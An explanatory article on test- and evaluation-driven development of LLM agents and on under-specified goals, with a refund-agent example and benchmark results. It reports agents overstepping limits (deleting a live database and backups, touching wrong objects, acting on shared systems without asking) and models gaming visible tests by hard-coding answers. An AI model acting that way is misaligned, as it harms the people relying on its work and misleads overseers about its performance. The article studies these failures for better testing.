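# Test-driven and evaluation-driven development of LLM agents with under-specified goals

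## Agents, tests and test-driven development

In test-driven development, a programmer first writes an automatic check for a behaviour, watches it fail, and only then writes the code that makes it pass. The method spread from the 1990s on, for programs whose right answers could be stated in advance. Since about 2023, developers have tried to apply it to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These agents take goals in ordinary language, often loosely worded, and can reach the same goal in many ways. Their developers usually call the tests "evaluations" or "evals", and the method "evaluation-driven development".

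### An agent with a refund to sort out

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. For example, an online shop might use one for customer support, with the instruction "sort out this customer's refund". A customer writes that her kettle leaks and she wants her money back. The model has no direct access to the shop's records, so it writes requests as text, such as a call to look up an order by its number. Ordinary software carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model might next request the refund policy, then an identity check, then a payment. Or the agent might ask the customer a question or hand the case to a member of staff.

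OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* distinguishes agents from simpler systems by whether the sequence of steps is fixed in advance. In a workflow, the developer sets the steps for handling a customer's message, such as extracting the order number, looking up the order and writing the reply. An agent has instructions and a set of tools, and it chooses which tools to use as it goes.

The software around the model is the harness. It gives the model its instructions, context and tools, and it runs the steps. Two shops can rent the same model and end up with different agents, because one harness puts the refund policy into the instructions and the other leaves the model to search for it. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, four engineers at the company that makes Claude therefore treat model and harness as a single thing under test. (They also use the phrase "evaluation harness"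 for something else, the separate software that runs the tests and adds up the scores.)

The same guide defines most of the terms used in agent testing. A task is one test case, with defined inputs and criteria for success. For the refund agent, it might consist of the customer's message, a practice copy of the shop's database recording that a $40 kettle arrived ten days ago, and a statement of what must be true at the end. A trial is one attempt at the task, and developers run several because the model's output varies between runs. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the world after the trial, which here means the contents of the database.

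What an agent says in the transcript can differ from the actual outcome. An agent may finish by saying that the money is on its way when the database shows no payment. Someone who checked the shop's accounts would fail that trial, even though it would pass if judged only by the closing message.

A grader is the code, AI model or person that judges how good a trial was. Anthropic's engineers sketch a set of graders for a similar task, a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid out no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. Very little of this is stated in the request "sort out this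 customer's refund", so whoever wrote the graders had to add requirements such as the spending limit, the identity check and empathy.

A test suite is a collection of such tasks with their graders. A suite for a support agent might cover refunds, cancellations and the cases that the agent should pass on to staff.

### The cycle on a five-line function

Kent Beck gave test-driven development (TDD) its present form. He showed it to a colleague in 1995 and published the standard book on it in 2002. By 2023, so many people were criticising other practices under the name TDD that Beck restated the steps in *Canon TDD*. The programmer lists the situations the new behaviour has to cover and turns exactly one of them into a runnable test. The programmer then changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidies the code if necessary, and repeats the process with another item until the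 list is empty.

Say the shop needs a function that calculates refunds. The list has three items: a return within thirty days gets a full refund, a later return gets nothing, and a faulty item gets a full refund at any time. The first test checks that a $40 item returned on day ten gives 40. It fails because the function doesn't exist yet. The programmer makes it pass in the quickest way, with a function that always returns the item's price. The second test checks that the same item returned on day thirty-one gives 0. It fails because the function still returns 40, so the programmer adds the time limit. The third test, for a faulty kettle returned on day thirty-one, fails until the programmer adds an exception for faults. Once all three pass, the programmer gives the time limit a readable name and reruns the tests to check that nothing broke.

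```python
def refund_due(price, days, faulty=False):
    within_window = days <= 30
    if within_window or faulty:
        return price
    return 0

assert refund_due(price=40, days=10) == 40
assert refund_due(price=40, days=31) == 0
assert refund_due(price=40, days=31, faulty=True) == 40
```

Programmers call the cycle "red, green, refactor", after the colours in which testing tools show a failure and a pass; refactoring is the tidying.

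Beck warns against turning the whole list into tests before writing any code, because getting the first test to pass may change the programmer's mind about something that all the others rely on, and they would then need rewriting. A team that writes its entire suite before it builds anything is therefore not doing TDD in Beck's sense, whatever the merits of that approach. Beck also warns against running the program and pasting its output into the test as the expected result. Much of a test's value lies in double checking, which requires an expected answer that came from somewhere other than the program.

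Researchers have since used the term "test-driven development" (TDD) more loosely. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 research and supporting records and reserves "full TDD" for work in which a relevant test fails before the code is written, the code then passes, and any restructuring preserves what already worked. Much of the reviewed work meets only some of these conditions. For instance, some of it pastes tests into the model's instructions or uses tests to choose among finished programs. In most of that research, the model is the programmer and the tests check ordinary code, whereas in agent testing the agent itself is the program under test.

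Behaviour-driven development (BDD) grew out of TDD in the early 2000s. Dan North, who taught TDD, kept meeting programmers who did not know where to start, what to test or what to call their tests, and he came to blame the word "test". In a March 2006 article for the magazine *Better Software*, he proposed describing behaviour instead, in sentences that a business analyst could read. Each description states a starting situation, an event and the results that should follow. One for the shop might read, "Given a kettle delivered ten days ago and a customer with a confirmed identity, when she asks for a refund, then $40 goes back to her card and she receives a confirmation." Software can turn each clause into a runnable step. This form suits agents better than a line of code does, because it describes a situation and a result but not how to get from one to the other. In its guide to running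 evals, OpenAI compares the process to BDD because the developer specifies how the system should behave before building and testing it.

### Four things the method takes for granted

Both methods rely on conditions that programmers seldom need to state, because ordinary code mostly meets them. In *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticize TDD and BDD for assuming settled requirements, pass-or-fail results and a program that stays reliable once it has passed. Anita, in *AI Agents, meet Test Driven Development*, focuses on a fourth assumption, that a known input gives the same output each time. The refund function meets all four conditions, but the refund agent meets none of them.

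1. The programmer knows the wanted result. For the kettle on day ten it is 40, but "sort out this customer's refund" leaves open whether a replacement or a voucher would do as well.
2. The same input gives the same output. The function returns 40 on every run, while the agent, given the same complaint twice, may pay at once the first time and ask for a photograph of the kettle the second.
3. A check comes out right or wrong. Either the function returns 40 or it does not, but an agent that finds the order, verifies the customer and then fails to issue the payment has still done better than one that gives up at the first message.
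4. The program in use is the program that passed the tests. The function stays as it is until a programmer edits it, whereas the agent may behave differently next month because the supplier has updated the model or the agent has stored notes on earlier customers.

TDD allows requirements to change during the work, although Xia and colleagues describe them as static. Beck expects the list of tests to grow as the work goes on, and North tells programmers to delete a test once its premise no longer holds. TDD requires only that somebody can say what the right answer is for the test now being written, which can still be hard with the refund agent.

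Software without AI can also produce varying output. A program that reads the clock or calls another company's service gives different results on different days, so programmers replace the clock or the service with a stand-in during tests. This doesn't work for an agent, because the part that varies is the model, and a test with a stand-in for the model no longer tests the agent. Variation also causes more trouble when several outputs are acceptable. Red Hat (2026) points out that ten runs of a single support question can produce ten different answers, all arguably correct. A test that compares the reply with one stored answer would then reject good replies.

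TDD is still useful to the people who build the agent. If the shop gives the agent `refund_due` as a tool, they can test the function as before, along with much of the harness. But the three tests don't check how the agent uses the function, such as whether it will enter ten days or thirty-one, or whether it will take "it leaks" to mean that the kettle is faulty.

### Two meanings of evaluation-driven development

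An early use of the term "Eval Driven Development (EDD)" is in *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products*, from July 2023. In it, the engineer Eugene Yan advised developers to collect prompts and expected outputs for their own task, use the results to choose instructions and models, and rerun the tests whenever they updated the system. He used the term again that October in *AI Engineer 2023 Keynote*, where he described evals as test cases that developers run before an update reaches users. An O'Reilly article traces the practice to machine learning, where teams have worked in cycles of experiment and measurement for a couple of decades.

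Yan advised developers to start from evaluations and to keep running them, and later writers have tended to use the name for one or the other. Some use it to mean writing the evaluations first. Anthropic's engineers recommend building evals for a planned capability before the agent can manage it, then improving the agent until it performs well. Red Hat likewise begins its cycle by defining criteria, and *Evaluation-driven development*, on Google's developer site web.dev, presents the practice as TDD "adapted for the uncertainty of AI".

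For others, such as Xia and colleagues, it means a process model in which evaluation continues throughout the agent's life, before and after release, and the order of test and code matters much less. Girme, Miller and fellow engineers at Airbnb go further in *Eval-driven development*. They call the practice the counterpart of TDD for generative AI, but they advise building a prototype, running it on 100 examples, reading every output, sorting the mistakes by type and only then writing the evals, which reverses the order Beck prescribes.

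Because the term has two meanings, some disagreements look larger than they are. *Should I practice eval-driven development?* on hamel.dev mostly advises against the practice because developers should write evaluators for errors they have found, not errors they imagine. Airbnb's engineers do something close to this and call it eval-driven development. People do disagree about whether anyone can write useful tests for an agent before seeing it fail, but their use of the term does not show which side they are on. Arize's *What Is Evaluation-Driven Development?*, from a company that sells evaluation software, calls the term "emerging vocabulary" and distinguishes it from the continuous evaluation of live traffic, which Xia and colleagues include in it.

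Both camps fit a broad definition in which developers use repeated, graded evaluation to decide what to change in an agent and what to release. This definition sets no requirement for when the tests are written.

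## What makes a goal under-specified

A goal is under-specified when its wording leaves out something that determines whether the result is acceptable. For example, "Sort out this customer's refund" leaves out whether a voucher is acceptable and the requirement that the agent check the customer's identity before paying.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a request is under-specified if its wording and the available context together fail to fix one intended sequence of actions. Including context is useful because the same request may be clear enough for an agent that has the refund policy and too vague for one that has never seen it. But requiring a single sequence of actions is too strict, because an agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the order and still make the same correct payment. A request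 can safely leave the order of those steps open, as well as the exact wording of the confirmation message if any polite and accurate message will do.

Difficulty is a separate problem from under-specification. If an agent has complete instructions and still can't work the payment tool, more detail about the goal won't help. A developer can check for this by first running the agent on a complete version of the task. A wrongly stated goal is also a separate problem. If a typo makes the shop's instructions allow returns within 300 days instead of 30, the agent has a definite but wrong limit and no missing information to notice.

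### Goal, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the intended task as a triple (g, c, k). The goal g is the final state or product that the user wants. The context c is what the agent needs to know to produce it, such as which records to use and where they are. The constraints k are the rules the agent must follow, including permissions, approvals and things to leave alone. Each part can be missing or ambiguous, where ambiguous means that the statement supports several reasonable readings, so there are six kinds of gap. The refund task can have all six.

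| Part | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Refund $40 to her card and send a confirmation" | "Sort out this customer's refund" | "This customer has written to us" |
| Context | "Order 1182; use the current returns policy" | "Her recent order", when she has placed two | No order named and no policy mentioned |
| Constraints | "Check her identity; ask staff before paying over $100" | "Be careful with large payments" | No limit or check mentioned |

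The parts of a goal describe what a piece of information does, regardless of where it appears. A spending limit is a constraint whether it appears in the request, the harness's standing instructions or the payment tool's description. Anyone checking for gaps therefore has to read all three together.

### Finding out whether a gap matters

A developer can list dozens of things that an instruction doesn't mention, most of them harmless. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort them by experiment. They start from a task that agents can do, remove one or two pieces of information from its wording, run agents on what is left several times, and compare the end states of the runs. (They divide the information slightly differently, with a separate heading for inputs such as files and databases.)

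The result depends on the number of successful runs and the number of distinct end states:

- If no run succeeds, the gap is outcome-critical.
- If some runs succeed and the end states differ, the gap is divergent.
- If the runs succeed and all end in the same state, the gap is benign, because the agents reliably filled it in.

The exception is when every run fails in the same way, because the shortened wording may then simply describe a different task. For example, cutting "users between 18 and 34" down to "users" leaves a clear question with a different answer. Pu and colleagues use a language model to spot such cases and discard them.

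Suppose the shop removes "ask staff before paying over $100" from its instructions. For the $40 kettle, every run ends in the same correct refund, so the gap is benign. For a $400 coffee machine, every run might pay without asking, which would make the gap outcome-critical. If the shop instead removes "to her card", some runs may refund the card and others may issue store credit, which would make the gap divergent. The class of a gap therefore depends on the task. It also depends on the agent, since a better model may correctly guess what a weaker one gets wrong.

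The method works only when the right answer is known, since otherwise nobody could count the successes. Ordinary variation can also look like the effect of a gap. For two of the three benchmarks they used, Pu and colleagues accepted a task if each reference model completed it at least once in three tries, so some of the variation they call divergent might have appeared with the full wording too.

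### What gaps do to an agent's work

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues measured the damage from each kind of gap. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. They wrote each task in seven versions, one complete and six with a gap, and ran each version three times on every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs.

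Every version of a task had the same checks. Completion means the agent produced the required result by the required steps. Compliance means it broke none of the intended restrictions, stated or not. Success requires both. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
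| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, goal gaps cut completion by 57.2 points. Constraint gaps cut it by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. With the constraints missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every finished run had broken a rule, so a team that checked only completion would have seen nothing wrong. Context gaps increased computing the most. Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per run than the 106,900 they used on complete tasks, probably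 because they were searching through possible sources.

Agents finished fewer tasks when goal information was missing, partly because some sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted. Nobody answered their questions in these runs, so stopping to ask counted as not finishing. But many runs stopped short without asking anything. In one pairing that Huang and colleagues examined closely, 112 of the 141 runs with a missing goal broke no rule but left the task unfinished, and only 55 of those 112 contained a question.

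The gaps also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often on complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when Huang and colleagues averaged over the gaps. A shop that uses carefully worded test tasks to pick its model may therefore pick the wrong one for customers who write "it leaks, please help".

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates under-specification from difficulty more strictly. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stay the same within a family. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name its object, and whether the operation touches a contained system or a shared one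 where mistakes spread. The agents worked without anyone confirming their actions.

Vagueness about the object lowered performance the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the object was fully named to 8.6% with the vaguest reference, such as "the old one" when several objects fit. Vagueness about the action lowered this share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Depending on the model and harness, agents touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this range as a share of all runs, for which the correct range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

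These results seem to conflict with AM-Bench, where an unclear goal reduced completion more than an unclear context did. This is probably because Ji and colleagues blur the wording of an operation that the agent can often still work out, whereas Huang and colleagues remove the description of the product itself. In the refund case, an agent told to "deal with order 1182" has a fair chance of issuing a refund, since the customer's complaint is attached. If it is told to "refund her order" and she has placed two, it has at best an even chance of choosing the right one.

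### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

The zero in the last row of the AM-Bench results may reflect unfair grading. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Huang and colleagues still grade the run against the original ban, so an agent that follows that instruction fails.

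There is a good argument for failing an agent that breaks a restriction nobody stated, because credentials are just as exposed whether or not anyone mentioned the restriction. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. Its instructions had not confined it to the test environment, so a grader that excused breaches of unstated restrictions would have passed the run.

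On the other hand, an agent can't obey a rule it has no way to discover, and the instructions here suggested the opposite of the rule. The score also can't be used to rank the agents, since all 20 pairings of model and harness got zero. Developers who trained or selected agents on such a score might get agents that refuse to use any tool without written permission.

An evaluation should record every breach, but count it against the agent only if the agent could have known better from the instructions, a tool's description or ordinary professional practice, or by asking. No shop should have to tell its agent to keep one customer's address from another. But the agent can't guess a spending limit of $100, which could as easily have been $50 or $200. If the agent pays $120 without having seen the limit, the test has revealed a fault in the shop's instructions, and the shop should write the limit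 down or build it into the payment tool. By this standard, the ambiguous version of the scheduling task is the better test of an agent, because it keeps a general ban on secret material and leaves the agent to work out whether the ban covers a particular file.

Relying on the agent's own caution would be unwise. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and in 64.0% on shared or live ones. The prospect of irreversible damage barely reduced how often they acted. For high-risk actions, Ji and colleagues recommend limits that the surrounding system enforces regardless of what the model decides.

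### Asking for what is missing

An agent can also fill a gap by asking the user. Pu and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 285 under-specified variants of tasks from three benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, where agents combine tools from different services, five models from late 2025 solved 87% to 100% of the complete tasks at least once in three tries. They solved 44.7% to 60.5% with one piece of information removed, and 35.5% to 43.5% with two removed. When the agents could question a simulated user, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 60.5% to 73.7% with one piece missing and from 38.7% to 80.6% with two. The drops show how much serious gaps hurt performance but not how common they are, because half of the MCP-Atlas variants were chosen to be outcome-critical.

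A tool for asking questions helps only if the agent recognizes that it needs to ask. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Whether agents notice a gap depends partly on what kind it is. Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than leaving the detail out, because the agent confidently picks a file, whereas an omission may prompt a question. In AM-Bench, by contrast, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. The two findings are compatible when the agents' questions are taken into account. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal and in 13.2% with an ambiguous one. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering these questions by replacing the result of each run that contained one with the average result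 of the same model and harness on the complete task. On that estimate, success was higher with a missing goal (36.6%) than with an ambiguous one (31.6%).

The estimate is generous, since it assumes that the answer supplies everything and ignores any damage done before the question. Even so, success with missing constraints rises only to 3.2%. Agents asked in 4.9% of those runs. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which agents asked more often as the object grew vaguer but not as the stakes rose. They suggest that an agent that sees three matching branches can ask which one the user means, while danger alone doesn't give it a specific question to ask. An agent that has never heard of a rule also has no specific question to ask about it.

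The harness also affects how often a model asks for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference arises because Codex makes asking an explicit option and OpenCode does not, but they did not test this.

More questions are not always better, because a person has to answer them. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some trials that the user was waiting to help, and in others that the user was very busy. Over 300 trials, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The share of intermediate goals it reached rose by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so the 142 extra questions added about nine points.

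A test of whether agents ask for clarification when they should needs clear requests as well as vague ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each case in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method for training agents to ask. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed widely in how often they judged correctly.

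Instructions alone don't seem to teach small models when to ask for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested this with questions about financial tables, a simpler setting than agent work. A 7-billion-parameter model prompted to choose between asking and answering asked about 41% of the time when the question was clear and only 33% when it was ambiguous. After training with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something informative, a model of the same size asked about 26% of the time on clear questions and 87% on ambiguous ones.

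*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the refund agent. The experiment gave simulated retail and airline service agents a second, small model that could ask the customer a question after each tool call. This questioner was trained on how much the customer's answer raised the model's own estimate of the probability of the customer's true goal. Across five agent models, it raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps. In a closer comparison, success without any questions was 15.4%. The untrained questioner lowered it to 14.9%. One trained on an AI judge's ratings of its questions lowered it to 13.2%, so questions that a judge rates highly can still fail to reveal what the customer wants.

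When an agent gets the missing information also matters, at least for some gaps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from asking questions in 84 of the LHAW variants and instead supplied the missing information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the length of a normal run. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded in at least one of three tries 40% of the time if they never learned the missing part of the goal, and 80% of the time if they had it from the start. The rate was 78% when they learned it at the 10% mark and 50% at the 30% mark, and by the 70% mark learning it no longer helped. The benefit of supplying missing inputs declined more slowly. This makes sense for refunds. An agent that has already paid the customer gains little from learning that she wanted a replacement, but one that is still searching can use an order number at any point.

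The paper's full results don't support its abstract's stronger claim that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than none. On code repair, agents that received goal information 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, against 46% without it. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, agents did so badly even with full instructions that timing made no clear difference. Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask for clarification whenever they chose on those workplace tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Checking the goal before starting is still reasonable, but the strong evidence for it comes from one benchmark of short tasks.

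### Goals that are unstated and goals that are unsettled

In all of these experiments with agents, the user has a settled intention, but the request leaves part of it out. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the original task text, Deng and colleagues' simulated customer has a fixed goal, and Gulati and colleagues hand back the exact words they removed. Such a goal is unstated, and an agent can find the missing part by asking the right person a good question.

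Knowing whom to ask is harder in a shop than in a benchmark. The customer knows whether she wants a refund or a replacement, but only the shop can say how much the agent may pay out without approval. If the shop's rules leave out that limit, an agent that can only talk to customers can't find it out, even by asking good questions.

In other cases the goal is unsettled because nobody has decided the answer yet. The customer may have written "I want my money back" without considering whether she would prefer a new kettle tomorrow. Or a kettle fails after fourteen months, and the shop's owner has never thought about faults that appear so late. If the agent asks the owner, she may say that it depends, or give a quick answer and take it back after seeing how it affects the next fifty cases. People's standards can change as they look at results, an effect known as criteria drift, which affects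 whether tests can be written first. A question may still help, because it makes the owner think. But her reply is a decision made on the spot, so the agent can't treat it as a report of an intention she already had.

People looking for information may not yet understand what they need, as research on libraries described long before there were agents. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1968 and 1982 on this point. Wen, Dong and colleagues also collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, which searches the literature and writes reports. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information that the first had lacked, most often about scope, such as a period or a population.

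Those 176 cases could be of either kind. A researcher who added "in Europe, since 2020" may have meant it from the start and forgotten to write it, or may have realized it was needed only after reading a report that covered the whole world. The logs don't show which. For their main experiment, Wen and colleagues removed details from complete questions, which again produces unstated goals. The three agents they tested mostly failed to notice the missing details. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, those answers lost more quality than the answers of agents that had noticed nothing, which may be because agents notice only the worst gaps. Citations stayed as accurate as before, so a grader that checked only the sources would have passed an answer even if it addressed the wrong question.

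When the owner hasn't settled on a goal, an agent can help more by giving them something to react to than by asking questions. It can set out a refund and a repair side by side with their costs, prepare a draft, or take a step that the shop can reverse. The developer who tests the agent has a harder problem, because a test needs an expected result. The developer can ask the owner about a goal that is merely unstated and record the answer. But if the owner hasn't decided what to do about the fourteen-month kettle, the developer has to choose the expected result and so sets the shop's policy.

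## Using tests as the specification of an agent

Whoever chooses the expected result for the fourteen-month kettle sets a rule that every later version of the agent has to follow. A test suite can therefore serve as a specification, because the decisions in its cases settle some of what "sort out this customer's refund" leaves open. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing tests early partly because two engineers can read the same description of an agent and disagree about an edge case, and writing a test makes them pick one answer. This works only for the edge cases somebody thinks of, and only if the test itself is sound.

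### Conditions on a good task

According to Anthropic's guide, two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on the same trial. If one of the shop's senior staff would accept a voucher as a remedy for the leaking kettle and another would not, the agent's score depends partly on which of them wrote the grader. The experts should also be able to pass the task themselves.

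Each task needs a reference solution, a known result that passes every grader. For the kettle task, a staff member could make the refund by hand in the practice database, send the confirmation and run the graders on the result. If that result fails, the task or a grader is faulty. The engineers suspect the same problem when a leading model fails a task in 100 out of 100 trials.

The task also has to make clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while its tests checked one particular location. The evaluation group METR found tasks that told agents to reach a stated score but passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

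A suite needs cases in which the agent should act and cases in which it shouldn't. Anthropic's engineers learned this while testing web search in Claude. Testing only questions that needed a search, such as one about the weather, could have led to a model that searched for almost everything, so they added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. Similarly, if a shop tested only deserved refunds, an agent that refunded everyone would score 100%.

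### A clear test of an unclear request

These conditions seem to rule out the requests that agents actually receive. A customer writes "it leaks, please help". If the test message has to state everything the grader checks, it must ask the agent to check her identity, put $40 on her card and then send a confirmation. An agent that handles this detailed message well may still do badly with the one she wrote.

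Keeping the request separate from the standard for judging the result solves this problem. The customer's message can stay vague as long as the agent can find the missing information in the shop's policy, records or standing instructions, or by asking. Two experts can agree on the right response to a vague message. If a customer with two recent orders writes "refund my order", both would want the agent to ask which one she means and refund nothing until she answers. The task then consists of her message, the two orders, a simulated customer who knows the answer, and a check that no refund was issued before she answered. In a matching task, the customer has only one order, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

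If experts still disagree after reading everything available to the agent, the goal is usually unsettled, and the owner has to decide before anyone can write the test. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing evaluation tasks partly to find out whether requirements are concrete enough to start building.

Even sound tests may not determine the general rule. Suppose the shop's tests require the agent to pay refunds of $40 and $60 by itself and to pass a $400 refund to staff. Any limit between $60 and $400 is consistent with these tests. Tests at $100 and $101 would narrow the range, but a reader of the suite would still have to guess that the limit applies to each refund and not to each customer.

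Language models often infer the wrong rule from tests. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) gave models tests for one of two rival rules, using the same inputs for both rules but different expected outputs. In one pair, both rules remove duplicates from a list, but one keeps the original order and the other sorts the result. The model Qwen3.6 followed the first rule of a pair in 92.5% of its programs and the second in 66.9%. It got both right for 60.6% of pairs, though this figure is rough because the 120 pairs came from only 20 families of rules. An older model, Qwen3.5, followed the first rule in 65% of the programs it wrote from tests for the second. Liang and colleagues report that Qwen3.6 followed either rule every time when it was given the rule in words. These programs were ordinary functions, but a team building an agent has good reason to state each rule in words and use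 the tests to check it.

### From a document to a tested prompt

Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD), a method that Rehan published in March 2026, uses both a document and tests. Engineers write a specification, and AI agents turn it first into tests and then into a prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Rehan compares this to compiling, in which software translates a programmer's code into a form that the machine can run. To change the agent, the engineers change the specification and compile again. (As Liang and colleagues point out, another 2026 method has the same abbreviation but a different purpose, limiting regressions when agents edit code.)

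The method has five steps:

1. An engineer writes the specification. For a customer-support agent, it describes seven tools and four policies in order of priority: never reveal private data, check identity before changing an account, get explicit confirmation before cancelling an order, and look up the account before answering questions about it. A decision tree gives the route for each kind of request. The agent has to end every turn by choosing a decision from a fixed list, such as "cancellation denied", so that a program can check it.
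2. A test-writing agent turns the specification into runnable tests, some visible and some hidden. The support agent typically had 47 visible and 45 hidden tests. The visible ones have to cover every branch of the decision tree. The hidden ones include reworded requests, values at the edge of a limit and altered tool results.
3. A prompt-editing agent revises the prompt until it passes all the visible tests.
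4. The harness runs the hidden tests on the finished prompt.
5. A third agent writes deliberately faulty versions of the prompt, such as one that skips the identity check. The harness runs the visible tests on each version to see whether any test fails.

The fifth step adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. The hidden tests guard against a prompt that passes the visible tests without following the rules behind them. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), five models passed nearly twice as many programming tests when they could see the tests, sometimes by writing the expected answers into the code. TDAD therefore stores the hidden tests where the editing agent can't access them and prevents the agent from changing the visible ones.

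In outline, the compilation loop looks like this:

```python
def compile_agent(specification, prompt):
    visible, hidden = write_tests(specification)
    failures = run(visible, prompt)
    rounds = 0
    while failures and rounds < 6:
        prompt = edit(prompt, failures)
        failures = run(visible, prompt)
        rounds += 1
    if failures:
        return "did not compile"
    return prompt, run(hidden, prompt)
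```

When fewer than ten tests fail, the editing agent gets up to eight attempts within a round.

Suppose the shop uses this method for its refund agent and gets ten visible and eight hidden tests. The starting prompt fails three visible tests because it doesn't mention the identity check. The editing agent adds the check and all ten visible tests pass, so the prompt has compiled. It then passes seven of the eight hidden tests. In the one it fails, a customer writes on day thirty-one that her kettle "drips", and the agent doesn't treat this as a fault.

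The next step uses five faulty prompts. One tells the agent to give out other customers' addresses, but the model refuses. The harness discards that prompt, because a fault that never appears in the agent's behavior can't be used to check the tests. Three of the other four fail at least one visible test. The last lets the agent pay more than $100 without asking staff, and it passes every visible test because none involves more than $60. The shop therefore needs to add a test that involves more than $100.

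Later, the shop revises the specification to allow vouchers. Twelve tests from the first version cover behaviour that should stay the same, and the new agent passes eleven of them.

| Score | Formula | The shop's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pass rate | Hidden tests passed ÷ all hidden tests | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% |
| Mutation score | Faulty prompts that fail at least one visible test ÷ faulty prompts that show their fault | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
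| Regression score | Old tests that the revised agent passes ÷ all old tests of behaviour meant to stay | 11 ÷ 12 = 92% |

### Results from 24 runs

Rehan tried the method on four agents, for customer support, data analysis, incident response and expense approval. Each had a first specification and a revised one that added a feature, such as flagging abusive messages or getting a manager's approval for expenses above a cap. Each specification went through the whole process three times, with new tests each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role, including the agent under test. The percentages in the table are averages over the runs that compiled.

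| Agent | Compiled, first version | Compiled, revised | Hidden pass rate, first version | Hidden pass rate, revised | Regression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 97.6% | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 96.6% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 80.3% | 97.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
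| All | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 97.3% | 77.7% | 97.2% |

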